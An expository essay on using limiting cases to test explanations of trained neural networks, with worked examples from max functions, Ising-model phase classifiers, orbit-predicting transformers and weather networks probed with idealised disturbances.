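# Interpreting trained neural networks through simplified limiting cases

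## What a limiting case is and what it can show

A limiting case is a boundary or extreme setting of a problem in which people already know the correct answer from a derivation, from physical theory or from having built the object. Physicists use such cases to check formulas. Researchers also use them to study trained neural networks, the kind of program behind today's language models, image classifiers and many weather forecasts. An automatic training process produces the inner workings of these programs, so developers have a program that works but no explanation of how. A limiting case lets them compare the network, at one point, with something they do understand.

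A match in the limiting case can show a great deal or almost nothing, depending on conditions that physicists can often assume hold but neural network researchers cannot.

### The parts of a network

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. The result is the unit's activation for that input. A common function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them a little at a time to reduce the network's error on a large set of examples. The range and frequency of inputs in that set make up the training distribution, and an input outside it is out of distribution.

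Most language models use the transformer design, which keeps a separate list of activations for each position in a text. Attention heads copy information from some positions to others. A head scores each position it can draw on, exponentiates the scores, and divides each result by their total to get weights that add up to one. It uses these weights to average the information it copies. ReLU or similar layers then process each position separately. Researchers often look in these activations for features, which are properties of the input that the network represents, often as directions in activation space.

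A network's behaviour is the set of outputs it gives for its inputs. Its mechanism is the series of internal steps by which it gets from input to output. It is easy to slide from one to the other, so here is a case small enough to check by hand. Suppose a network has the job of outputting the larger of two numbers, a and b. One way to do it is

b + ReLU(a − b)

If a is larger, the ReLU passes on the difference and the sum comes to a. If b is larger, the ReLU gives zero and b is left. Another way is

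½(a + b) + ½ReLU(a − b) + ½ReLU(b − a)

which starts from the average and adds half the gap. These formulas give the same output for every pair of numbers there is, so no test of behaviour will ever separate them, however extreme the input. The mechanisms differ all the same.

The gap matters more in large models, where one of the possible mechanisms may be a bad one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of networks, warns that models with identical outputs on a test can run radically different computations, some of which rely on brittle shortcuts. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding that some image models identified fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them, a shortcut that works on a test set full of anglers.

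### How a limit checks a theory

In relativity, a body of mass m moving at speed v has kinetic energy (γ − 1)mc², where c is the speed of light and γ is 1/√(1 − v²/c²). We can't check this formula by everyday intuition, but we can check it at low speeds, where Newton's mechanics works and the kinetic energy is ½mv². For small v, γ is 1 + ½v²/c² plus much smaller terms, so the relativistic formula reduces to ½mv². If these two lines of algebra had given mv² instead, we would know the formula was wrong.

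Passing the check is weaker evidence than failing it, because the low-speed limit rules out many errors but not all of them. For example, a student who wrongly replaces m with γm in Newton's formula gets ½γmv², which also reduces to ½mv² at low speed. At one per cent of the speed of light, the student's formula, the correct one and Newton's agree to better than one part in ten thousand. At ninety per cent, the correct formula gives 1.29mc² and the student's gives 0.93mc².

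Physicists routinely check their results against limiting cases. *Blending physical knowledge with mathematical form in physics problem solving* (2018) describes how they usually derive an expression, imagine one of its quantities becoming extremely large, extremely small or equal to some notable value, and compare the result with physical intuition. In *Sensemaking of physics equations*, Hofmann, Klein and colleagues (2026) surveyed 31 physicists at one university faculty about this and related strategies. The respondents called the strategies indispensable and judged limiting cases harder for students than checking units. Although the sample was small and came from one place, these findings will surprise few people who have taught physics.

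### Where to take the limit in a network

A researcher who wants a limiting case of a network must first decide what to take to zero or infinity. A formula has a few named quantities to choose from, but a network has perhaps billions of unlabeled weights.

The most obvious thing to simplify is the input. The researcher leaves the trained network unchanged and gives it something extreme or artificially simple, such as a very large number, a prompt with one relevant word, or an idealised atmosphere with a single disturbance. The researcher can also change the weights, for instance by multiplying them all by an ever larger factor until the network becomes a cruder object that mathematicians can describe exactly. A third option is to simplify the problem before training and train a small network, called a toy model, on it, in the hope of working out on paper what the network has learned.

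An extreme input leaves the network unchanged, while scaling up the weights gives a related network that nobody trained. Simplifying the training problem gives a new network, so any conclusion drawn from it must still be checked against the original. In *Evaluation, Tuning and Interpretation of Neural Networks for Meteorological Applications*, Ebert-Uphoff and Hilburn (2020) advised meteorologists to build synthetic inputs that vary one property at a time, and also to train stripped-down networks, such as one that processes each pixel without using its neighbours. They recommended that meteorologists who find a strategy in the simpler network then ask whether the original uses it too. Five years later, Sharkey and colleagues still listed, among the risks of studying small toy models, that researchers would develop methods that fail on the systems they care about.

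Researchers can also, without taking any limit, write a network's weights by hand or compile a short program into them, so that they know its mechanism before the study begins. Such networks are useful for testing interpretation methods, though they reveal nothing directly about networks that learned their weights from data. If a method's account of such a network is wrong, there is little reason to trust the method on a network whose mechanism nobody knows.

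### The larger of two numbers

Return to the network that outputs the larger of a and b. Suppose that it does well on ordinary inputs and that someone proposes that it computes the exact maximum. A rival proposal is that it computes a smooth maximum,

(1/k) log(exp(ka) + exp(kb))

with k = 5. This is a standard smooth approximation to the maximum. The larger exponential dominates the sum, and the logarithm turns it back into something close to the larger input. A further rival uses the recipe of an attention head: weight a and b by exp(5a) and exp(5b), divide by the total, and take the average. The table gives what each proposal predicts.

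| Input | Exact maximum | Smooth maximum, k = 5 | Attention-style average, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 3, b = 0 | 3 | 3.00000006 | 2.9999991 |
| a = 1, b = 0.8 | 1 | 1.063 | 0.946 |
| a = 1, b = 1 | 1 | 1.139 | 1 |

The first row is an obvious test, with one input far above the other. The network should output 3, but if it does, we learn almost nothing about how, because the exact and smooth maximum agree there to about seven decimal places. A larger gap between a and b only makes the agreement closer. When a = b, the boundary case, the two exponentials are equal and the smooth maximum overshoots by (log 2)/5, or about 0.139, so a single measurement distinguishes it from the exact maximum.

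From this example one can read off what an informative test needs.

**A limiting case can serve as a check only if someone knows the answer independently.** The larger of 1 and 1 is 1 by the meaning of the words, whatever the network does. Physics teachers choose examples that meet the same requirement. *Problem Solving and the Use of Math in Physics Courses* recommends the half-Atwood machine, in which a block on a table is tied, over a pulley, to a hanging weight. Without friction, the weight falls freely if the block has no mass, and nothing moves if the weight has no mass. If the weight has a third of the block's mass, the acceleration is a quarter of free fall, but hardly anyone knows that before working it out from the formula, so this case can't check the formula. Many tasks, such as writing a poem about autumn, have no limiting case in which the correct answer can be derived.

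**Rival mechanisms must predict different results.** An extreme case can fail this requirement, as a = 3, b = 0 does. Whether a case meets it also depends on which rivals someone has thought of. At a = b = 1, the attention-style average gives exactly 1, the same as the exact maximum, because an average of equal numbers is that number. The test that ruled out the smooth maximum therefore can't rule out this average. Distinguishing it from the exact maximum requires near-ties such as a = 1, b = 0.8, which are not a limiting case. A list of rivals is never complete, so a passed test rules out only the mechanisms on the list.

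**The network must use the same mechanism in the limit as on ordinary inputs.** Physicists rarely have to worry about this, because an equation stays the same across its range. But a ReLU network applies a different linear formula for each combination of active and inactive units, and an extreme input may produce a combination that ordinary inputs never do. Taking weights to a limit causes a more direct problem, because it changes the network itself. In the smooth maximum, k acts as a weight. Raising it from 5 to 50 reduces the overshoot at a = b from 0.139 to 0.014, and the overshoot vanishes as k goes to infinity. A researcher who studied the network in that limit would find an exact maximum, which the trained network does not compute.

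### When the network fails in the limit

Failure in a limiting case is less conclusive for a trained network than for a physics formula. A formula for kinetic energy that gives wrong results at low speed is wrong because its author proposed it for all speeds, but nobody claimed that the network would work for all inputs.

Suppose that training used numbers between 0 and 10, and that the finished network computes

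b + ReLU(a − b) − 0.3 ReLU(a − 50)

The last term's ReLU gives zero on every training example, so the training error never changes the factor of 0.3. Unless the training procedure shrinks unused weights, the factor keeps its random initial value. The network computes the maximum exactly on every input in its training range, but at a = 1,000 and b = 0 it outputs 715 instead of 1,000. This error doesn't refute the mechanism that computes the maximum within the training range.

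The failure does refute the claim that the network outputs the larger of any two numbers, which is the claim that matters to someone who plans to run it on numbers in the thousands. But it doesn't show how the network handles numbers between 0 and 10. A failure matters much more when the limiting case lies within the training distribution. Exact ties between a and b may be rare in training, but near-ties are common enough, and a network that returned 1.139 for two ones would have a fault that also affects its outputs on ordinary inputs.

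### Interventions and faithfulness

Behaviour alone cannot show whether the network uses one mechanism throughout. For that, researchers have to go inside, and their main instrument is the intervention: change or remove an internal value, let the rest of the network run as normal, and see what happens to the output. Removing a value goes by the name of ablation. Replacing it with a value saved from a run on some other input is patching. The measured effect is a simple difference,

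effect = M(normal run) − M(altered run)

where M is a score for the output, for instance how strongly a language model favours the right word over a wrong one.

Sharkey and colleagues describe an experiment in which a researcher runs a language model on "the capital of Italy is" and saves its activations. The researcher then runs the model on "the capital of France is" and, at one chosen component, replaces the activation with the saved one. If the output moves from Paris towards Rome, that component carries information that distinguishes the two prompts. Sharkey and colleagues point out that the experiment misses what the prompts have in common. Both ask for a city, so any activation that represents this fact is the same in both runs, and swapping it changes nothing.

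An intervention can distinguish the two ReLU formulas above, although no behavioural test can. At a = 3 and b = 0, ablating the unit that computes ReLU(a − b) reduces the output from 3 to 0 in the network that computes b + ReLU(a − b), and from 3 to 1.5 in the one that starts from the average. At a = b, both ReLUs already output zero, so ablating them changes nothing in either network. The input that best separates an exact maximum from a smooth one therefore cannot separate two exact ones. The choice of limiting case depends on which hypotheses are being compared and on whether the test is behavioural or an intervention.

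An explanation is faithful if it describes the mechanism the network uses, rather than just matching its outputs. In their survey, Barez and colleagues report a common working standard for circuits, the sets of components that supposedly carry out some task. Ablating the circuit should damage the behaviour, which shows that the circuit is necessary. Keeping the circuit and overwriting everything outside it with values from another run should preserve the behaviour, which shows that the circuit is sufficient. Circuits small enough to understand seldom pass both tests. The survey says that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of a behaviour's variation, though it gives that figure in passing and I would not rely on it heavily. A plausible reason for the shortfall is that large networks often have several routes to the same output, so when one is blocked another may still produce it.

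Interventions can also push a network out of distribution. A researcher who ablates a unit has to replace its activation with something, commonly zero, the unit's average activation or its value on a different input, and the later layers may never have received that value in combination with the other activations. Sharkey and colleagues count this among the known weaknesses of methods that perturb a network, because the perturbation itself can cause unusual behaviour. They also complain that researchers in the field have too often treated hypotheses as conclusions, and that explanations which looked convincing have later turned out to be false.

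Interventions are best used to test predictions made beforehand. Checking that the same units matter in the limit and on ordinary inputs is not enough to establish whether the same mechanism runs in both. In the network that computes b + ReLU(a − b), the ReLU unit matters at a = 3, b = 0 and is idle at a = 0, b = 3, though the mechanism is the same. A proposed explanation has to come with a prediction of how much the output will change when a given unit is removed, both in the limit and on a representative sample of ordinary inputs. If the predictions are right in the limit but wrong on the sample, the limiting case has shown only how the network behaves in that limit.

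## Networks trained on solved physics problems: magnets and planets

Two problems that physicists solved on paper long before anyone trained a network on them, a simple magnet and a planet orbiting a star, have become standard tests of what a network has learned. The correct answer for the magnet is obvious at very low and very high temperatures. Newton's law gives the correct answer for the planet in every case, but it is an open question whether a network that predicts orbits well uses that law at all.

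### The magnet at its two extremes

The Ising model is a grid of spins, each pointing up (+1) or down (−1). Its energy is

E = −J Σ sᵢsⱼ

where the sum runs over neighbouring pairs and J is the strength of the coupling, so neighbours that agree lower the energy. Close to absolute zero, all the spins point the same way. At very high temperatures the coupling hardly matters and the spins are random. The order breaks down at a critical temperature in between, which for an infinite square grid is exactly 2/ln(1 + √2), or about 2.269 in units of J. Physicists measure the order by the magnetisation m, the average of all the spins. It is 1 or −1 when the spins are aligned and close to zero when they are random.

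Carrasquilla and Melko (2016), in *Machine learning phases of matter*, trained a network with 100 hidden units to sort simulated snapshots of this grid into a cold and a hot phase, using a broad range of temperatures on both sides of the critical temperature. On new snapshots at the same temperatures, the network classified 94 per cent correctly for a 10 × 10 grid and up to 99 per cent for a 40 × 40 grid.

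To explain this success, they worked out by hand a network with only three hidden units. Each unit adds up the spins with equal weights and fires if the sum passes a threshold. The first fires if m > ε, the second if m < −ε, and the third if m > −ε, where ε is a small positive number. If the first or the second fires, the grid is magnetised and the network outputs "cold". If only the third fires, m lies between −ε and ε, and the output is "hot".

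They then trained a three-unit network from random weights and plotted the weighted sum inside each unit against the magnetisation, m, of each snapshot. After training, the sums were nearly linear functions of m, as in the hand-made network. Only snapshots with mixed spins can show that the weights are nearly equal across the grid, because unequal weights would scatter their points. When every spin has the same value, the sum is m times the total of the weights, whatever the individual weights are.

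Carrasquilla and Melko made this plot for the three-unit network, not the 100-unit one. Their evidence for the larger network was indirect. They tested it, without retraining, on snapshots from a triangular grid, whose critical temperature is 4/ln 3, or about 3.641. Its outputs switched from cold to hot at 3.636, and those of the hand-made network at 3.634. Magnetisation doesn't depend on which spins are neighbours, so a network that measures it should also work on a new grid.

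A network could tell the aligned grid from the random one using energy instead of magnetisation. All neighbouring pairs agree in the aligned grid and about half agree in the random grid, so counting disagreements would also classify both correctly. A grid with its top half up and its bottom half down distinguishes the two methods. Its magnetisation is zero, but on a 40 × 40 grid with edges that wrap around, only 80 of the 3,200 neighbouring pairs disagree. The hand-made network outputs "hot" for this well-ordered snapshot. *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) similarly points out that a classifier that ignores energy can get ordered snapshots wrong when their magnetisation is low.

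Other networks trained on the model may use more than magnetisation. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025), a review, describes a study of trained weights that found both magnetisation and domain walls, the boundaries between up and down regions. A classifier can also rely on a different quantity from the one a physicist would choose. In *TetrisCNN for interpretable detection of phases of matter* (2026), a network was trained on data from a quantum simulator, a laboratory system that imitates a magnet. The network relied on a uniform magnetisation that did not correspond to the later onset of the alternating, antiferromagnetic order.

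### Training on the extremes alone

Abuali, Clarke and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning of phase transitions with minimal examples*, trained two versions of a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the grid. One was trained only on the extremes, where the phase is certain, using perfectly aligned grids and random grids with exactly half the spins up. The other was trained on simulations at 20 temperatures around the critical one. The table compares both with the exact solution. The exponent ν describes how fast the apparent critical temperature approaches the true one as the grid grows, and γ/ν describes how fast the peak in the fluctuations rises.

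| Quantity | Exact | Trained at 20 temperatures | Trained at the two extremes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical temperature | 2.2692 | 2.2683 ± 0.0006 | 2.2664 ± 0.0029 |
| ν | 1 | 1.02 ± 0.04 | 1.21 ± 0.12 |
| γ/ν | 1.75 | 1.79 ± 0.07 | 1.92 ± 0.13 |

Training at the extremes was enough to locate the transition, but it gave poor estimates of the transition's details. The last figure in the table is a more favorable estimate than the one from a plain fit to all grid sizes, which gave 2.07 ± 0.02 and contradicts the exact value. On 256 × 256 grids, the network trained at the extremes gave an average output barely above 0.6 at a temperature of 2.25, where the grid is still in its cold phase and the output should be near 1. Abuali and colleagues suspect overfitting.

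Much of this may have a simpler explanation. Many functions give the right answer for both aligned and random grids, and training on those grids alone doesn't favour any one of them for the grids in between. Medina, Arlego and Lamas (2025) report results consistent with this in *Uncovering Magnetic Phases with Synthetic Data and Physics-Informed Training*, where they also trained only on ideal patterns. Five hidden units were enough to identify the cold phase almost perfectly, but the critical temperature estimated from the outputs fluctuated with the size of the hidden layer and settled only above 400 units. The larger networks did generalise usefully to grids with spins removed at random, which were absent from training. One gave an estimate of 0.597 for the density below which the grid never orders, close to the accepted value of 0.593.

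### A lattice with no magnetisation

Carrasquilla and Melko's second case is more instructive because they built test inputs to separate two explanations. In the Ising lattice gauge model, the spins sit on the edges of a square grid, and the energy depends on the product of the four spins around each square. In the lowest-energy states, called ground states, this product is +1 for every square, so each square has an even number of down spins. A vast number of arrangements satisfy this rule, and their magnetisation does not distinguish them from random ones.

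A plain network with 100 hidden units did no better than guessing. A convolutional network, trained on ground states and completely random states, classified 10,000 test states without an error. It could have done this by checking the rule square by square, or by detecting a global pattern found in ground states, where lines drawn across every edge with a down spin form closed loops. Both methods give the same answers for ground states and completely random states.

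So Carrasquilla and Melko constructed states that satisfied one description and not the other. For the first set, they flipped spins at regular positions in ground states, which broke the rule in many squares but preserved the global order. The network classified most of these as hot, and its accuracy on test sets that also contained random states fell to 50 per cent for dense flips and 55 per cent for sparser ones. For the second set, they cut ground states into four pieces and joined pieces from different states, which disrupted the loops but left the rule intact except along the seams. The network classified these as ground states with high confidence, so its classifications depended on the local rule.

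They again built a matching network by hand, with one filter for each of the 16 possible arrangements of four spins. It outputs "cold" only if every square obeys the rule, and it too was perfect on the original test states. But it can't be an exact account of the trained network. The stitched states contain violations along their seams, so the hand-made network would output "hot" for them. The trained network output "cold", so it can evidently do so despite some violations.

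### Planets: the inductive bias probe

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network trained on planetary orbits had learned a law, rather than which quantity it measured. They simulated solar systems with up to ten planets each and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals. They left out the planets' pull on one another, so each path is an ellipse, which is a solved problem. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins between −50 and 50 astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun). They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position as a token, as a language model predicts the next piece of a word. The training set had 10 million sequences and 20 billion tokens.

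The transformer's predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where R² is the share of the variation that the predictions account for and 1 is perfect. A high R² is not impressive on its own here, because planets move little between observations and simply repeating the last position also scores well. But one step ahead, the transformer's squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of repeating the last position, and 100 steps ahead it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

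To find out whether this relied on Newtonian mechanics, Vafa and colleagues devised an inductive bias probe. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some generalisations over others when the examples fit several. The probe begins with a proposed state, a set of quantities that should determine everything else. For an orbit, these are the relative position, the relative velocity and the masses. They made 100 small data sets of 100 examples each, with a different linear function of the state as the output in each data set. They then fine-tuned, or further trained, a separate copy of the transformer on each data set and ran all 100 copies on the same new inputs.

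Suppose that two of these inputs come from different solar systems but have the same state. Whatever function a copy has learned, it should give both inputs the same output if it generalises by the state. Vafa and colleagues therefore compared the outputs for pairs of inputs xᵢ and xⱼ across the copies. With the squared-error measure that they chose for orbits, the similarity of a pair is

I(xᵢ, xⱼ) = −average over D of (m_D(xᵢ) − m_D(xⱼ))²

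where m_D is the copy fine-tuned on data set D. They computed the same quantity for an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state as its input. If the transformer generalised as the oracle does, the two similarities would match for every pair. They did not. The copies often gave similar outputs for very different states and different outputs for nearly identical ones.

A second experiment asked for the force itself. Newton's law gives its size as

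F = G m₁m₂/r²

with G the gravitational constant, m₁ and m₂ the masses and r the distance between them. Fine-tuned on one per cent of the true force vectors in our own solar system, the transformer predicted the rest badly. Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned it on force magnitudes from thousands of simulated systems and applied symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They did this for five samples of the predictions and got five formulas. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not contain the distance at all. With the oracle's predictions, the same search found Newton's law every time.

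They conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. I read the five formulas more cautiously, because according to the paper's appendix the samples were different sets of points from the same fine-tuning run, and a network with fixed weights computes one function. Probably no short formula fits that function, and the search returned a different poor one each time. Two of the five have the form cos(cos(...)), which always lies between 0.54 and 1 and so describes a force that hardly varies. The formulas are still evidence against the fine-tuned network having learned Newton's law, but they are not evidence that it contains five separate laws.

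The oracle also had an advantage. A planet much lighter than its star follows almost the same path whatever its mass, so the recorded positions barely reveal that mass, although the force depends on it. Vafa and colleagues partly compensated by including two true force values from each test system in the training data. They also trained a new transformer on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, where the positions do reveal the masses. The probe results stayed poor, and the search returned m₁/exp(r), so missing information about mass can't be the whole explanation.

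### Changing the set-up

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the way the transformer received its data. Each of the 7,000 bins starts with its own random list of numbers, so neighbouring bins are at first no more alike than distant ones, and the network has to learn from examples which bins are adjacent. When Liu and colleagues examined the transformer that Vafa and colleagues had released, the direction in these lists that best matched the true coordinate reached an R² of only 0.86. Such imprecise positions would make it hard for a network to compute distances, let alone the inverse square of a distance. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the network might store positions more accurately in a form that their linear method can't read.

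In small experiments on a point swinging back and forth along a line, they found that the error of the map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 D^(−1.15) V^(1.33)

for D training tokens and V bins. By this formula, doubling the number of bins takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good.

To fix this, they dropped the bins and fed in the coordinates as plain numbers. But small errors then built up when the network predicted from its own predictions, and the planet would fall into the sun or fly away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training made the network robust to such errors. With a well-chosen amount of noise, it predicted more accurately than the versions with bins.

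The last change was to the context length, the number of past positions available to the network. For a short time step Δt, Newton's law gives the next position from the last two:

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + (Δt)² a(t)

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the acceleration a(t), the force per unit of mass, bends it. Because earlier positions aren't needed, Liu and colleagues trained networks with a context length of 2 and compared them with networks that had a context length of 100.

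After these changes they could read the force from the activations. A linear readout of the best layer matched the force with an R² of about 0.999 in the network with two positions and about 0.9 in the network with 100. The readout of the ellipse's dimensions and orientation was better with 100 positions (about 0.998) than with two (about 0.9). Liu and colleagues call the first network Newtonian and the second Keplerian, after Kepler, who described orbits as ellipses before Newton explained them. The Keplerian network made better forecasts, so choosing between the two by accuracy would favor the one with the poorer readout of force.

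Their problem was also easier than the original because every training orbit had one planet and a star with the same gravitational strength, so the force depended only on the planet's position. A network could represent that force without representing how force varies with mass. An R² of 0.9 is also a weaker result than it looks, since the force always points from the planet towards the star and even a rough record of position will correlate with it.

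The two papers establish that accurate orbit prediction is poor evidence that a network has learned Newtonian mechanics, and that ordinary choices about the training set-up affect which physical quantities can be read from a network. They don't establish that any of these transformers predicts orbits by computing a force. They also test different things. Liu and colleagues describe the 2025 result as a failure of forces to emerge in the internal representations, but Vafa and colleagues had examined the outputs of fine-tuned copies, not the activations of the original. Neither paper reports running the inductive bias probe on the 2026 networks.

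### The original network or the fine-tuned one?

In the force experiments, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned for 10,000 steps, which changed the weights, so the outputs they analysed belong to the fine-tuned networks and not the original. They define a foundation model as a learning procedure that takes in data and returns a predictor, and they say that they study how the model learns instead of what its fixed representations encode. This is sensible if one plans to adapt a model to new tasks, but it gives only indirect evidence about the mechanism that the original network uses to predict orbits. A good score could come from what fine-tuning added, and a bad one could mean that the original contained the state but that a hundred examples were too few for the network to learn to use it in the new task.

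Their own results on the board game Othello show that the second possibility can occur. A transformer pretrained to predict moves scored no better on the probe than one that started from random weights. Yet when both learned to report which player had more pieces on the board, the pretrained one reached 96 per cent accuracy and the other 75 per cent. Pretraining had left useful information about the board in the weights that the probe scores did not reflect.

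One can learn more about the original by varying the earlier training while keeping the fine-tuning the same. *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (Christou, Kar and colleagues, 2026) did this with binned orbits, fine-tuning each network on 25 force values per orbit. Predicted directions were scored by the cosine of their angle to the true force, where 1 is a perfect match. A plain network averaged 0.337. A network trained on positions relative to the star, with an extra objective that linked each body's successive positions, averaged 0.544. Since the fine-tuning was the same, the gain must come from the earlier training, though the comparison used only one training run of each kind and 0.544 is still far from a perfect match.

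A direct answer requires interventions on the original network. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) intervened on a transformer trained on random routes through Manhattan. An earlier study had reconstructed a street map from this network's outputs, found it incoherent and concluded that the network had not learned the real one. Beckmann and colleagues found an accurate map in the network's activations. When they changed its encoded position to an intersection next to the destination, it moved to the destination next in at least one test scene for 99.3 per cent of the intersections they could test. The network made illegal turns mostly on unusually long routes, where its signal for the current position weakened and it confused one intersection with another.

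The same kind of test would suit the orbit networks. Liu and colleagues used a time step of 0.2, so (Δt)² is 0.04. If their two-position network uses the force to predict the next position, then adding a small amount to the force encoded in its activations should shift the predicted position by roughly 0.04 times that amount, in the same direction. Their paper reports only linear readouts, which can show that the activations encode the force but not that the network uses it.

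## Weather models tested on idealised atmospheres

Meteorologists know how a simplified atmosphere responds to a single disturbance, although no single formula gives the correct weather forecast. Since 2023 they have used such simplified cases to examine neural networks whose forecasts are as good as those of the physics-based models at national weather centres.

A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into a grid and steps the equations for motion, heat and moisture forward in time. A weather network uses learned weights instead of these equations. Pangu-Weather, the network in the best-known of these tests, takes in the height of 13 pressure surfaces and the wind, temperature and humidity on each, plus a few surface fields, and outputs the same quantities for a later time. Its developers trained four separate networks, with time steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours. The training data covered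 1979 to 2017 and came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. For longer forecasts, the output is fed back in as the next input.

### Why a good forecast settles little

Training only rewards a network for getting the next state of the atmosphere approximately right on ordinary weather. *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model* (Hakim and Masanam, 2023) points out that a network could do this by encoding how air moves and disturbances spread, or by matching patterns. Forecasts for years outside the training set don't show which it has done, because those years contain much the same kinds of weather.

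Weather networks can make much of a short forecast without exchanging information between distant places. In *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding*, Beylich, Tempest and colleagues (2026) bypassed the middle layers, which pass information across the globe, in three weather networks. Without these layers, GraphCast still predicted six-hour changes in the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface, about 5.5 km up, that had a correlation of 0.82 with the full network's predictions. For Aurora and ArchesWeather, the correlation was 0.61. These networks receive two successive states of the atmosphere, the location and the time of year, which is apparently enough to continue a moving wave pattern for a few hours.

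A local disturbance is a harder test, because physics limits how fast its effects can travel. The equations of a physics-based model enforce that limit. In a network, information passes between variables only through relationships learned from data, as *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency* (2026) notes. Hakim and Masanam therefore expected a disturbance in one place to immediately change Pangu-Weather's output worldwide.

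### Geostrophic balance

Most of these tests involve geostrophic balance, in which two forces on moving air cancel. Pressure differences push air towards low pressure, and the Coriolis effect, caused by the Earth's rotation, deflects moving air to the right in the northern hemisphere. When the two balance, the wind blows along the pressure contours instead of across them.

Air that crosses a weather system of width L at speed U changes its velocity by roughly U in the time L/U, so its acceleration is about U²/L. The Coriolis acceleration is fU, where f is twice the Earth's rotation rate times the sine of the latitude. Their ratio is the Rossby number:

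Ro = U/(fL)

For a wind of 10 m/s, an f of 0.0001 per second and a width of 1,000 km, fL is 100 m/s and Ro is 0.1. The acceleration is a tenth of the Coriolis term, so the pressure force must cancel most of that term, and the wind is within about ten per cent of balance. The balance becomes exact as Ro goes to zero.

A storm cell 10 km wide with the same wind has a Rossby number of 10 and is far from balance. At the equator f is zero, so balance is impossible at any width. The limit therefore gives a known answer for large, slow systems away from the equator. There, the wind is g/f times the slope of a pressure surface, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, so a slope of 100 m over 1,000 km gives a wind of about 10 m/s.

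### Four disturbances in an averaged atmosphere

Hakim and Masanam used the average atmosphere of a season as their background. It is smoother than any single day in the training data. It is also not steady: given the average as input, the network predicts some change. They removed that change at every step. If N is the network, x the state of the atmosphere and x̄ the average, the rule is

x(t + 1) = N(x(t)) − [N(x̄) − x̄] + F

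where F is an optional source, such as heating. With x = x̄ and no source, the right-hand side is x̄, so the atmosphere stays as it is for ever. Anything that happens after a disturbance must come from the disturbance. The price is that the system under test is the network plus a fixed correction.

| Experiment | Background | Disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| Tropical heating | December–February average | 0.1 °C per day, within 15° of the equator, centred on 120° E |
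| Extratropical cyclone | December–February average | Trough at 40° N, 150° E, with the wind, temperature and humidity that usually accompany it |
| Geostrophic adjustment | December–February average | The same dip in the 500 hPa surface, with no wind or temperature change and nothing at other heights |
| Hurricane | July–September average | Low pressure at 15° N, 40° W, at several strengths |

**Tropical heating.** In the classical Matsuno-Gill solution, steady heating draws in air along the equator and creates a rotating gyre on either side of it, at the western end of the heated region. Waves also spread into the middle latitudes. Pangu-Weather produced all of this, with stronger waves in the winter hemisphere, as theory predicts. The disturbance spread gradually from the source, contrary to what Hakim and Masanam expected. By day 20 the height anomalies exceeded 100 m. The experiment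 cannot show whether that is a reasonable size for such weak heating, because Hakim and Masanam did not run a physics-based model for comparison.

A trough at high altitude should set off an extratropical cyclone at the surface to its east, and a packet of waves should then travel downstream faster than any one trough. After two days the network had produced a surface cyclone east of the trough, and by day four the wave packet had reached western North America. Small storms resembling polar lows formed behind it, in cold air over warmer water. When the background state was summer, the cyclone grew much less and the small storms did not appear.

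The geostrophic adjustment test starts out of balance, with a dip in the pressure surface and no wind around it. Air should first accelerate into the low, then turn to the right until it flows along the contours, while the low partly fills.

| Time | Depth of the low | Wind in Pangu-Weather |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 m | None |
| 1 hour | 89 m | About 5 m/s, into the low |
| 3 hours | 74 m | Up to about 10 m/s, turned clockwise but still inward |
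| 6 hours | 58 m | Nearly parallel to the contours |

A rough estimate of the expected timing assumes that the pressure force per unit of mass stays fixed at P. Air that starts from rest then has the speed (P/f) sin(ft) towards the low and (P/f)(1 − cos(ft)) along the contours, so after time t it has turned through an angle of ft/2. At 40° north this is 10° after one hour, 29° after three and 58° after six, and a quarter turn takes about nine hours. The network's wind turned faster. The discrepancy is at least in the expected direction, because the low was filling, which weakens the pressure force and lets the wind turn more quickly.

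At the equator, where there is no Coriolis effect to turn the wind, the same disturbance drew air straight into the centre of the low. Signals also travelled east and west along the equator at around 20 m/s, a typical speed for tropical gravity waves.

**Hurricane.** Weak lows are not expected to become hurricanes on their own, and hurricanes get their energy from condensing water vapour. In Pangu-Weather, lows weaker than about 5 hPa did not intensify, while stronger ones did so rapidly and moved north-west, as Atlantic hurricanes do. Hakim and Masanam then reran a strong low that had intensified, this time with the initial humidity set to zero, and it decayed. Pangu-Weather has no explicit term for the heat of condensation, so it must have learned some link between moisture and growth. That link may not be the causal one, since storms in the training data presumably also weaken when they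 meet dry air.

Hakim and Masanam conclude that the network encodes realistic physics in these experiments. They call the agreement qualitative, if not quantitative, which seems right to me. The experiments clearly rule out their original hypothesis of an instant global response. They are less informative about rival hypotheses that would also predict the correct patterns and directions.

### A rival explanation for the adjustment

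A network could produce a state near geostrophic balance without representing either the pressure-gradient force or the Coriolis force. Nearly every large weather system in the training data is close to this balance, so a network that pulled any unusual input towards something typical would end up near it too.

The states at one and three hours are evidence against this. Air at 5 km altitude does not typically flow straight into a low, but the two forces should produce this flow before they balance. Hakim and Masanam used the 1-, 3- and 6-hour networks for this experiment, and each network probably supplied its own row of the table. If so, the outputs of three separately trained networks form one plausible sequence.

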